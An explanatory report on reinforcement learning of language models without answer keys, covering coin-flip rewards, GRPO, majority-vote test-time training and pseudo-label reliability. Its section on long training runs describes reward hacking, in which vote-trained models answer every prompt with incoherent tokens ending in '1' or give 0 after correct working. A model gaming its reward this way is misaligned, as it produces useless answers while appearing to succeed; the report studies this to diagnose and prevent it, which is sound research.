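# Can Language Models Improve Without External Grounding? Majority-Vote, Entropy and Random Rewards

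## What it means to train a model without checking its answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn more reward. When developers use it to improve language models at mathematics, a program ordinarily sets the reward by checking the model's final answer against an answer key. In 2025, several research groups removed this check and reported that test scores still rose. In an extreme case, described in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a coin flip deciding each reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. The same training with rewards based on correct answers added 29.1 points.

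Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet training with them produced almost three quarters of the usual gain. Either the model acquired new ability from something other than the reward, or training brought out ability it already had from pretraining. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the training works and of what exactly is lost when answers aren't checked.

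### Pretraining, rollouts and verifiable rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights slightly after each error. The result is a base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pretraining text included a large share of mathematics, but the model was still trained to continue documents. Given a problem, a base model may solve it, repeat itself until it runs out of space, or drift off topic. The model samples each token at random according to the probabilities, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A rollout is one complete response sampled this way during training.

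Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses that variation. The model answers each training question several times. A program compares the final answer in each response with a reference answer and gives the response a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The model never sees a worked solution, and the answer key provides only one bit of information per response. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) trace the term to the training recipe for Tülu 3, a family of open models, and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

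### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and credits a response for doing better than the prediction. GRPO instead compares each response with the model's other responses to the same question. This saves the memory that the second network would need, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

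1. Take a question $x$ and sample $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from the current model. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 per question; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Normalize the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

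4. Update the weights so that responses with positive advantages become more probable and responses with negative advantages less so. Then sample afresh.

If all $G$ responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so when a response ends correctly, training reinforces any wrong steps in it as much as the rest.

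The update in step 4 maximizes this objective, averaged over questions and sampled responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big\{\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big\}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the weights being updated, divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the direction its advantage favours, the clip removes the incentive to move it further. Shao and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and left out the original algorithm's penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model.

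### Why a coin flip should have no effect on average

Suppose each reward $r_i$ is 1 with probability $\gamma$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of the question or response. Every model then has the same expected reward, $\gamma$. Changing the weights cannot raise it, so the policy gradient, the direction of steepest increase in expected reward, is zero. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues start their analysis from this result.

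GRPO estimates its direction from samples, and the same conclusion holds there. Write $g_i$ for the change of weights that would make response $i$ more probable:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. Right after sampling, every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1, the clip has no effect, and GRPO moves the weights along the average of $A_i g_i$ over the group. The coins fall independently of the responses, so the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

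$$\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i\right) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\mathbb{E}(A_i)\,\mathbb{E}(g_i)$$

Step 3 subtracts the group mean, so the advantages in a group always sum to zero. The coin flips give all $G$ responses the same chance of reward, so every response has the same expected advantage. Since these equal expectations sum to zero, $\mathbb{E}(A_i) = 0$ for each response, and the expected update is zero too. For a fair coin, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove the stronger result that the advantage is symmetric around zero, so an advantage of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative.

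Take one question and four responses, of which only the first is correct. An answer key gives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update favours the correct response, and would do so every time. Four fair coins, on the other hand, can fall in 16 equally likely ways:

| Responses that receive a 1 | Ways | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Sum for the correct response over these ways |
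|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or all four | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = 0 |
| Two | 6 | +1 | −1 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Three | 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3 × 0.58 − 1.73 = 0 |

The correct response moves up in seven of the sixteen cases, down in seven, and doesn't move in two. The same is true of each wrong response, however many of the four are correct. Random rewards therefore don't favor right answers even when the model is mostly right. Such a model collects most of its random rewards for right answers but, as Shao and colleagues note, it collects most of its random penalties for them too.

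The effect of coin-flip rewards cancels out only on average. In any single round they still change the model, because with four responses the advantage has an average size of 0.81 even though its mean is zero. A run of several hundred rounds is therefore a random walk through the space of possible models, and it can end with a better or worse model than it started with. Oertell and colleagues expected a flat accuracy curve after averaging over random seeds (independent repetitions with different random draws). In their individual GRPO runs, accuracy rose under one seed and fell under another.

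Even if the pushes on the weights average to zero, average accuracy can still change, for two reasons. First, accuracy is not a linear function of the weights, so the effects of opposite pushes may not cancel. A model that starts at 13% accuracy, for example, has far more room to improve than to get worse. Second, the clip may stop the pushes themselves from cancelling. Shao and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 64 questions and split these 1,024 responses into batches of 128, so the model was updated eight times before it was sampled again. From the second update onwards, the ratios differ from 1 and the clip can take effect. Researchers dispute how much this matters and have run experiments to test it.

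### External grounding and where it gets in

External grounding is information from outside the model about which answers are correct, such as an answer key, the result of running a program, a proof checker's verdict or a human reviewer's judgment. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a precise result about training without it. If a coin flip sets every reward, independently of the question, the response and the history of the run, and no other training decision uses the answer key, then replacing the key with any other, even a false one, does not change the probability of any possible course of training. The proof compares two runs that have different keys but use the same random draws. Their questions, responses, rewards and updates match at every step because no step uses the key.

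That theorem depends heavily on its condition on "every other decision", and researchers can break the condition without touching the reward, for example through their choice of training questions. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues rewarded only wrong answers. They took the model's most frequent answer to each question and kept the questions where that answer was wrong, which is impossible without an answer key. Even a set of questions chosen without regard to the model carries some human judgment, because its compilers decided which topics and levels of difficulty to include. Those compilers also often resemble the people who compile the tests.

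Answers can also enter through the choice of prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is extremely sensitive to the text around a question. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the same group, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, with no training. That is nearly as large as the gain from training with coin-flip rewards. A researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the best score has used the test's answer key, even though it never appears in the training code. Prompts can also lower scores. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reports that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around the user's question, sharply lowers the accuracy of the Qwen base models. A starting score measured with that template is probably too low, which would make any gain measured from it too large.

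Scores also depend on the parser, the program that finds the final answer in a response and decides whether two answers are the same. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the extraction step alone can shift scores on MATH, the larger collection behind MATH-500, by up to 10 points. In one audit they review, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A model can therefore gain points by learning to put its answers in the form the parser accepts. Even without an answer key, a reward based on agreement among the model's own answers needs a parser to decide whether "1/2" and "0.5" agree, and people wrote the parser's rules with correct answers in mind.

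Selecting among results after training is the easiest use of labels to overlook. Mao and colleagues trained a partly pretrained checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open seven-billion-parameter model, sixteen times with random rewards on a fixed set of responses. Its accuracy on simple synthetic arithmetic problems began at 13.5%. The average gain over the sixteen runs was 4.5 points, while the best run finished at 80.0%. Anyone who published that run alone would report a gain of 66.5 points from random rewards, though most of it would come from using labelled test scores to choose the run. Keeping the best of many checkpoints from a single run creates the same problem. Shao and colleagues avoid selecting among checkpoints by reporting the score at the final step, smoothed over ten steps.

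### Elicitation and learning

A gain made without any external grounding could be either elicitation or learning. Elicitation makes a model reliably use an ability it already has. Learning here means gaining an ability that no reasonable prompting or sampling would have drawn from the starting model. Shao and colleagues lean towards elicitation. They read their results as support for the hypothesis that RLVR, at the scale of open research, "triggers latent" abilities in the base model, and in their 2026 revision they write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

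Information theory does not rule out learning without grounding, however. Mao and colleagues point out that a mathematics problem with a unique answer already determines that answer, so no uncertainty about the answer $Y$ remains once the question $X$ is fixed ($H(Y \mid X) = 0$). The model lacks the ability to compute the answer, and that ability can in principle improve without new facts. They propose to measure "reachability", the best expected performance that a model can attain under a stated training procedure, supply of information and budget. On this view, the line between elicitation and learning depends partly on how much effort counts as reasonable. If a definition leaves that vague, people will disagree in ways that no experiment can settle.

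Several tests help in interpreting a reported gain. A well-prompted baseline shows what the model can do before this training, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least beat it. Questions written after pretraining ended cannot have leaked into the pretraining data, so a model that answers them correctly is not recalling them. The starting model's pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, shows what it could already answer within $k$ attempts. Replication in other model families shows whether a gain comes from the method or from one model's pretraining. A random-reward control, run with identical settings, measures how much of the gain occurs even when the reward carries no information. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, recommends such controls as a routine diagnostic.

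Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt, this chance is $1 - (1-p)^k$, which is 96% for $p = 0.05$ and $k = 64$. If training makes the model solve that question almost every time, pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises from 5% to nearly 100%, while pass@64 rises by only about 4 percentage points. That pattern indicates that training elicited an ability the model already had. But a larger $k$ also gives the model more chances to guess correctly, so at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is weaker evidence of ability when there are few possible answers.

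Researchers in this area skip replication more often than any other test. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and few go beyond 32 billion parameters. Results from these small open models of 2024 and 2025 may not hold for the strongest systems of 2026.

### The benchmarks

This report repeatedly refers to four sets of competition-style problems, including MATH-500, AMC and AIME. MATH-500 is a standard subset of the MATH collection, which covers algebra, number theory and other fields. Researchers usually score it by pass@1. Each question is worth 0.2 percentage points, and the sampling error at 50% accuracy is roughly two points, so the choice of questions can't explain a rise of 21.4 points. AMC contains problems from the American Mathematics Competitions for school students. The best entrants advance to a harder contest, the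 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and Shao and colleagues average the score over eight attempts to reduce noise. Comparing the two years is useful because the 2025 problems appeared after the knowledge cutoff of every model in their study. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, true answers kept a clear advantage, and the rewards that used no answer key changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, at most little more than one problem.

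## Rewarding the majority answer: test-time reinforcement learning

Unlike coin-flip rewards, majority-vote rewards depend on what the model wrote, but they still need no answer key. A program puts the same question to the model many times, finds the most common final answer, and rewards every response that ends in it. This answer, called the majority-vote pseudo-label, stands in for the true answer. Despite the name, it often has far less than half the votes.

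*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced the method as test-time reinforcement learning. A month later, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) described the same reward and called it Self-Rewarded Training. Both papers built on the older observation that the most common of many sampled answers is right more often than a single sample. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves, while Shafayat and colleagues trained mostly on separate question sets and for long enough to see the method break down.

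### One round of training

TTRL starts from a test question with no answer attached.

1. Sample $N$ responses from the current model and extract their final answers $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_N$. Zuo and colleagues used $N = 64$.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label, where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a]$$

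3. Reward each response for agreement with it:

$$r_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = \hat{y}]$$

4. Keep 32 of the 64 responses and update the model on them with GRPO, exactly as if $\hat{y}$ had come from an answer key.

The updated model then answers the questions again, and a new majority vote replaces the pseudo-labels, so they change as the model does. Zuo and colleagues trained for 10 episodes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024, since the smaller and harder sets needed more training. Later methods such as *TTVS* (2026) keep the same voting rule and change other parts of the procedure.

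### The gains on each benchmark

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark and measured pass@1 over 16 responses per question. Besides the three sets of competition problems they used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form. The scores before and after training, in percent, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
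|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without its long-reasoning mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

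Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 27.3-point rise on AIME 2024 amounts to about eight more problems solved out of 30. Models outside the Qwen family also improved on most of the mathematics benchmarks, though generally by less. No model gained much on GPQA-Diamond, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse.

These models trained on the same questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. To find out how much this mattered, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose on all of them, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. They also trained the same model on the MATH-500 test questions with the true answers, which gives an approximate upper limit for training on votes. Accuracy with votes stayed close to that limit.

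Much of the gain probably has little to do with whether the majority answer is correct. Rewards assigned by coin flip raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, without training on the test questions. Differences between easy and hard problems also suggest that the vote's correctness matters little. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. On the easiest level, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2% and responses shrank from 1,751 tokens to 985. Responses were capped at 3,072 tokens. Before training, the model wrote its longest responses to the easiest problems and got about three quarters of them wrong, probably because it failed to stop and state an answer. Training it to finish would raise its score without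 teaching it any new mathematics.

### When a vote beats a single answer

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out when a jury is wiser than a juror. Suppose that there are two possible answers and that nine voters each pick the right one with probability $p$, independently of one another. The majority is right when at least five of them are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=5}^{9} \binom{9}{k} p^k (1-p)^{9-k}$$

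This comes to about 73% for $p = 0.6$ and about 27% for $p = 0.4$, so voting amplifies whatever lean the voters already have. With 65 voters, the figures become roughly 95% and 5%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, apply this calculation to TTRL and separate two errors. The first is sampling error, where the model favours one answer but the sampled responses happen to favour the other. Its probability is at most $e^{-2m(p-1/2)^2}$ for $m$ responses, so it shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. The bound is loose (27% for 65 voters at $p = 0.6$, where the true figure is about 5%), but they need only the rate. The second error occurs when the model favours a wrong answer. Sampling more responses doesn't reduce this error and only makes the wrong answer more certain to win. In their runs on AMC with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct,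 going from 16 to 32 to 64 responses made the pseudo-labels steadier and training smoother. A trainer can't tell from the responses which questions have a wrong favourite, since a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

Condorcet's calculation assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. Samples from one model share its weights, pretraining text and prompt, so if one sample makes a mistake, the next is likely to make it too. The samples are independent draws once the question is fixed, but $p$ varies from question to question, and the model's overall accuracy is the average of these values. Take a model with 60% accuracy that has $p = 0.9$ on half the questions and $p = 0.3$ on the other half. A majority vote over nine samples is right on 99.9% of the first half and 9.9% of the second, which averages to 55%. Voting therefore makes this model less accurate,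 whereas nine independent voters with 60% accuracy would reach 73%.

Real questions also differ from the two-answer case in that they can have many wrong answers, which usually helps the vote. An AIME problem, for example, has a thousand possible answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and spreads the other 80% evenly over sixteen wrong answers. In 64 responses, the right answer appears about 13 times and each wrong one about three times, so the most common answer is almost always right even though 80% of the responses are wrong. Something like this happens in practice. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 12.9% of AIME 2024 attempts correctly, but in Zuo and colleagues' experiment its first votes were right on 37% of the questions.

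Majority voting stops helping when wrong answers coincide. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex tasks the most common answer may reflect a systematic mistake, and that a vote discards all information about the losing answers. Wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions because there are only a few options, which may be one reason TTRL gained so little on GPQA-Diamond. Wang and colleagues found that TTRL lowered accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice benchmark, from 39.5% to 10.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from 53.6% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

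### How reliable the pseudo-labels are

Zuo and colleagues argue that training can work with labels that are right only 37% of the time because a reward can be right even when the label is wrong. If the true answer is 12, the pseudo-label is 7 and a response ends in 5, the response gets a reward of 0, just as it would with an answer key. They call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses on average. Most responses were wrong and disagreed with the label, and 92% of the rewards matched those from the true answers.

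That 92% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that gave every response a reward of 0 would be right about 87% of the time for a model with 12.9% accuracy. GRPO would learn nothing from that rule, since it learns from which responses get a reward of 1. On questions with a wrong pseudo-label, every response that gets a 1 is wrong.

GRPO's normalization makes this worse. If a fraction $f$ of the responses agrees with the label, the mean reward is $f$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, and each agreeing response gets the advantage

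$$A^{+} = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

The normalized advantage of a majority answer is 0.33 with 90% agreement and 3 with 10% agreement. With an answer key, a large boost for a rare success makes sense because the success is real. Under majority voting, low agreement means that the model's answers are scattered and the label is least trustworthy. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) identified this mismatch in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and tested it by replacing the normalized advantages with constants. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy after TTRL from 15.8% to 20.6% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 75.0% on MATH-500.

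The same group measured how an answer's frequency relates to its correctness by sampling 64 answers to each question and grouping them by how often each appeared. Very frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones were mostly wrong. At frequencies in between, the share of correct answers varied sharply from one frequency to the next, so frequency was a poor guide to correctness. Standard TTRL trains on these mid-frequency answers just as it does on the rest.

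Their remedy, Debiased and Denoised test-time Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), fills at most half of each question's training batch with responses that match the pseudo-label, takes the rest from the rarest answers, and gives every response a fixed advantage of +1 or −1. After the reinforcement learning, it samples 128 more responses per question and fine-tunes the model on those that agree with the new majority. Averaged over AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500, DDRL scored 52.9% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, against 45.9% for TTRL. The difference was smaller on Qwen2.5-3B, at 41.6% against 40.3%, and was 4.5 points on the one Llama model they tested.

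The sources of those gains only partly support the diagnosis. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, selecting the responses and fixing the advantages together added 1.1 points, while the final fine-tuning added 5.9 by having the model imitate the majority answers once more, when its responses strongly agreed with one another. On the Llama model, however, cleaner selection accounted for most of the gain, so the problem with mid-frequency answers seems to be real but uneven across models.

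Wang and colleagues try to limit the damage from unstable votes. They don't try to correct wrong answers that the model favours, because they argue that nobody can detect these without outside information. Their method trains on pairs of responses, one that agrees with the vote and one that doesn't, and makes smaller updates when the majority is narrow. It also stores the responses to any question on which all samples agreed. If a later vote contradicts the stored answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. They report that, across six benchmarks and five models, the method matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods, including TTRL, in 24 of 30 cases.

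Two of those 24 cases are ties in which every method collapsed on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, the new method beat TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The large differences came where TTRL had done harm. On the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 45.3% with the new method and 10.9% with TTRL. Smaller updates on doubtful questions therefore protect fairly well against such harm and improve accuracy modestly.

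In a similar refinement, *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a positive label only under strict agreement and uses negative labels to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks candidate answers with an external tool. The tool supplies external grounding, so it can correct a wrong majority answer, which reweighting the model's own votes can do only by luck.

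### What happens when training runs long

A model can increase this reward by giving the same answer more consistently, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that, for a single question, if training keeps rewarding the model's most likely answer, the probability of that answer goes to 1, whether or not it is correct.

Wang and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its starting accuracy was 0.8%. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed near zero throughout training. The average share of responses that agreed with the most frequent answer rose towards 100%, while test accuracy fell to zero.

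Over many questions there is a still easier way to agree with oneself, which is to give the same answer to all of them. Shafayat and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They updated it with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. Each step used 16 questions and 32 responses to each. They trained on three question sets in separate runs and tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC:

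- 12,000 problems from MATH,
- 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023,
- DAPO, a collection of 17,398 harder problems, mostly from a competition training website.

On the first two sets, training on majority votes matched training on true answers within the statistical error. On DAPO, the vote-trained model's accuracy rose at the usual rate until between steps 400 and 600, then fell steeply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The vote-trained model peaked at about 75% of the other model's final performance. A full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at 16 questions per step, so the decline began before the model had seen every question once. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to a collapse.

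The decline coincided with a sudden rise in the model's reward and a sharp shift in its token probabilities away from those of the starting model. By step 1,200 the model was answering every prompt with a string of incoherent tokens followed by the final answer 1. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. When every response ends in 1, every response agrees with the majority and earns the full reward.

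*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated the required 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a given torque, it derived the right expression and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward. In these two cases the model could still work through the science, and training had changed only the final answer it gave.

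Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the collapse. Stopping early worked, because accuracy peaked at about the same step on all the test sets, and a held-out 1% of DAPO with its answers was enough to find that step. But those 174 or so answers are external grounding, even though they never enter the reward. Another method generated the pseudo-labels once, from the model before reinforcement learning, and kept them fixed. The model could then no longer raise its reward by changing what counted as the right answer, so training was stable and reached about the same accuracy as with labels renewed at every step.

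The third remedy is to train on easy questions. They kept the easiest third of DAPO, judged either by the starting model's true pass rate or, without labels, by the share of votes that went to its most frequent answer. They saw no collapse over three passes through this subset, which took about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy was comparable to training with true answers on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model from a later generation, also collapsed on the full set but not on the easy third. The reward on the easy questions soon settled around 0.9, which left the model little to gain by hacking it. They expect that the model could still collapse with more training.

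Frozen labels may have a drawback that Shafayat and colleagues did not see. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but captured much less of the update that true answers would have produced. The two results do not strictly conflict, since one concerns accuracy after hundreds of steps and the other the direction of individual updates. So far, the evidence suggests that fixed labels keep long runs stable but may make each step less effective.

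When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model did not collapse to giving the same answer to every question. Instead, it quickly settled on one answer for each question, and training on a question stops once all 32 responses to it agree. A large set keeps supplying new questions on which the model's responses still differ, and these push it towards a universal answer. However, a small set does not prevent the model from settling on wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues' run on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 showed.

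The step counts would surely differ for the strongest systems of 2026, but the incentive would be the same because it follows from the reward. The incentive also applies to self-play systems that use majority votes to grade answers to questions they wrote.

### Questions that began with a wrong majority

Zuo and colleagues found that training on majority votes can raise a model's average accuracy above that of its initial vote, which should be the limit if a vote can only return the answer the model already prefers. On AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than that of its initial majority vote over 16 responses. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 64 responses was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% after. Some questions must therefore have gone from a wrong majority answer to a right one, although training on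 the votes for those questions alone would have reinforced the wrong answers.

Wilson and colleagues tested for this directly, on questions outside the training set. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes on 256 questions per step, with 16 responses to each, then sampled 64 responses to each of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66. This was about three times the rate expected from resampling alone, so training repaired perhaps nine questions. Of the problems that started with a correct majority, 4.4% lost it, which is less than resampling alone would produce. Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in models trained on the test questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up solving about 90% of the MATH-500 problems that its initial majority had solved, plus some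 others.

When a question's majority answer is wrong, the correction has to come from training on other questions. Wilson and colleagues explain that this can happen because all questions share one set of weights, and each update sums the contributions of the whole batch. They estimate that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In their first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. To a first approximation, the combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the contributions of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

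Wrong labels do little harm in this way as long as their effects do not line up. The simplest case is random error. Suppose that someone flips each true reward $r$ (from 1 to 0 or the reverse) with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$ and leaves the original advantage multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as large and points in the same direction. The useful part eventually grows in proportion to the number of questions in the batch, while the random part of the errors grows only with the square root of that number.

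Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of two updates using their cosine, corrected for sampling noise, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, flipping 20% of the true rewards at random left the cosine with the true-reward update at 1, within error. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right lowered it to 0.29. Flipping 31% this way lowered it to −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. Majority-vote errors resembled random ones. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the cosine between the update from the majority vote and the update from the answer key was between 0.997 and 1.013, and every interval included 1.

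This may also explain the collapse. Wrong answers to a geometry problem and a counting problem have little in common, so the errors cancel. Once a model starts answering 1 to unrelated problems, its errors all push training in the same direction, and increasing the batch size won't average them out. Wilson and colleagues stopped too soon to see this, but there were signs of trouble. The randomness of the vote-trained model's output rose sharply after step 15, and the share of its responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% to 75% between steps 8 and 20.

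The comparison of directions also leaves out questions on which the responses were all right or all wrong, since an answer key gives no update on them. That left 164 of the 256 questions in the main batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. Where every response was wrong, a vote could still have reinforced the most common mistake, which may partly explain why the runs diverge even though their updates agree so well. Wilson and colleagues do not explain the divergence, but they note that the errors build up across steps slightly faster than chance alone would produce.

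The best evidence of what voting adds comes from comparing it with training on true answers. After 20 steps, training on votes had raised the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, about nine tenths of the 26.2-point gain from true answers. It had raised the accuracy of the majority answer over 64 responses by 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from true answers. Voting mostly made the model give its most common answer more reliably, and only slightly improved that answer. These results come from one model trained for 20 steps, with two runs per reward, and the model belongs to a family that improves even with random rewards.

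A majority answer that changes from wrong to right also does not have to mean a new ability. At step 10, the vote-trained model had a correct majority on 54% of the hardest problems but produced at least one correct answer among 64 responses on 86% of them. So on about a third of these problems, the model produced the right answer but not as its majority answer. Training on other questions can make the right answer the most common one by helping the model finish its work more often or make fewer algebra mistakes. This is elicitation if the starting model's samples already included the right answer.

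## Rewarding confidence: entropy minimization

Majority voting rewards a response for matching the model's other answers. In the spring of 2025, several groups instead rewarded the model's confidence, computed from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Most versions of this reward need neither an answer key nor a parser to find the final answer, so they also work on tasks such as writing code, where two correct responses rarely look alike.

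The usual measure of confidence is entropy. A probability distribution has low entropy when it concentrates on a few options and high entropy when it spreads over many. Entropy minimization trains or steers a model, without labels, to put more probability on the options it already assigns high probability.

### Entropy of tokens and entropy of answers

At position $t$ of a response, the model gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ a probability $p_t(v)$. The entropy of this next-token distribution is

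$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability. It is highest when all tokens are equally likely, reaching 11.9 (with natural logarithms) for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's.

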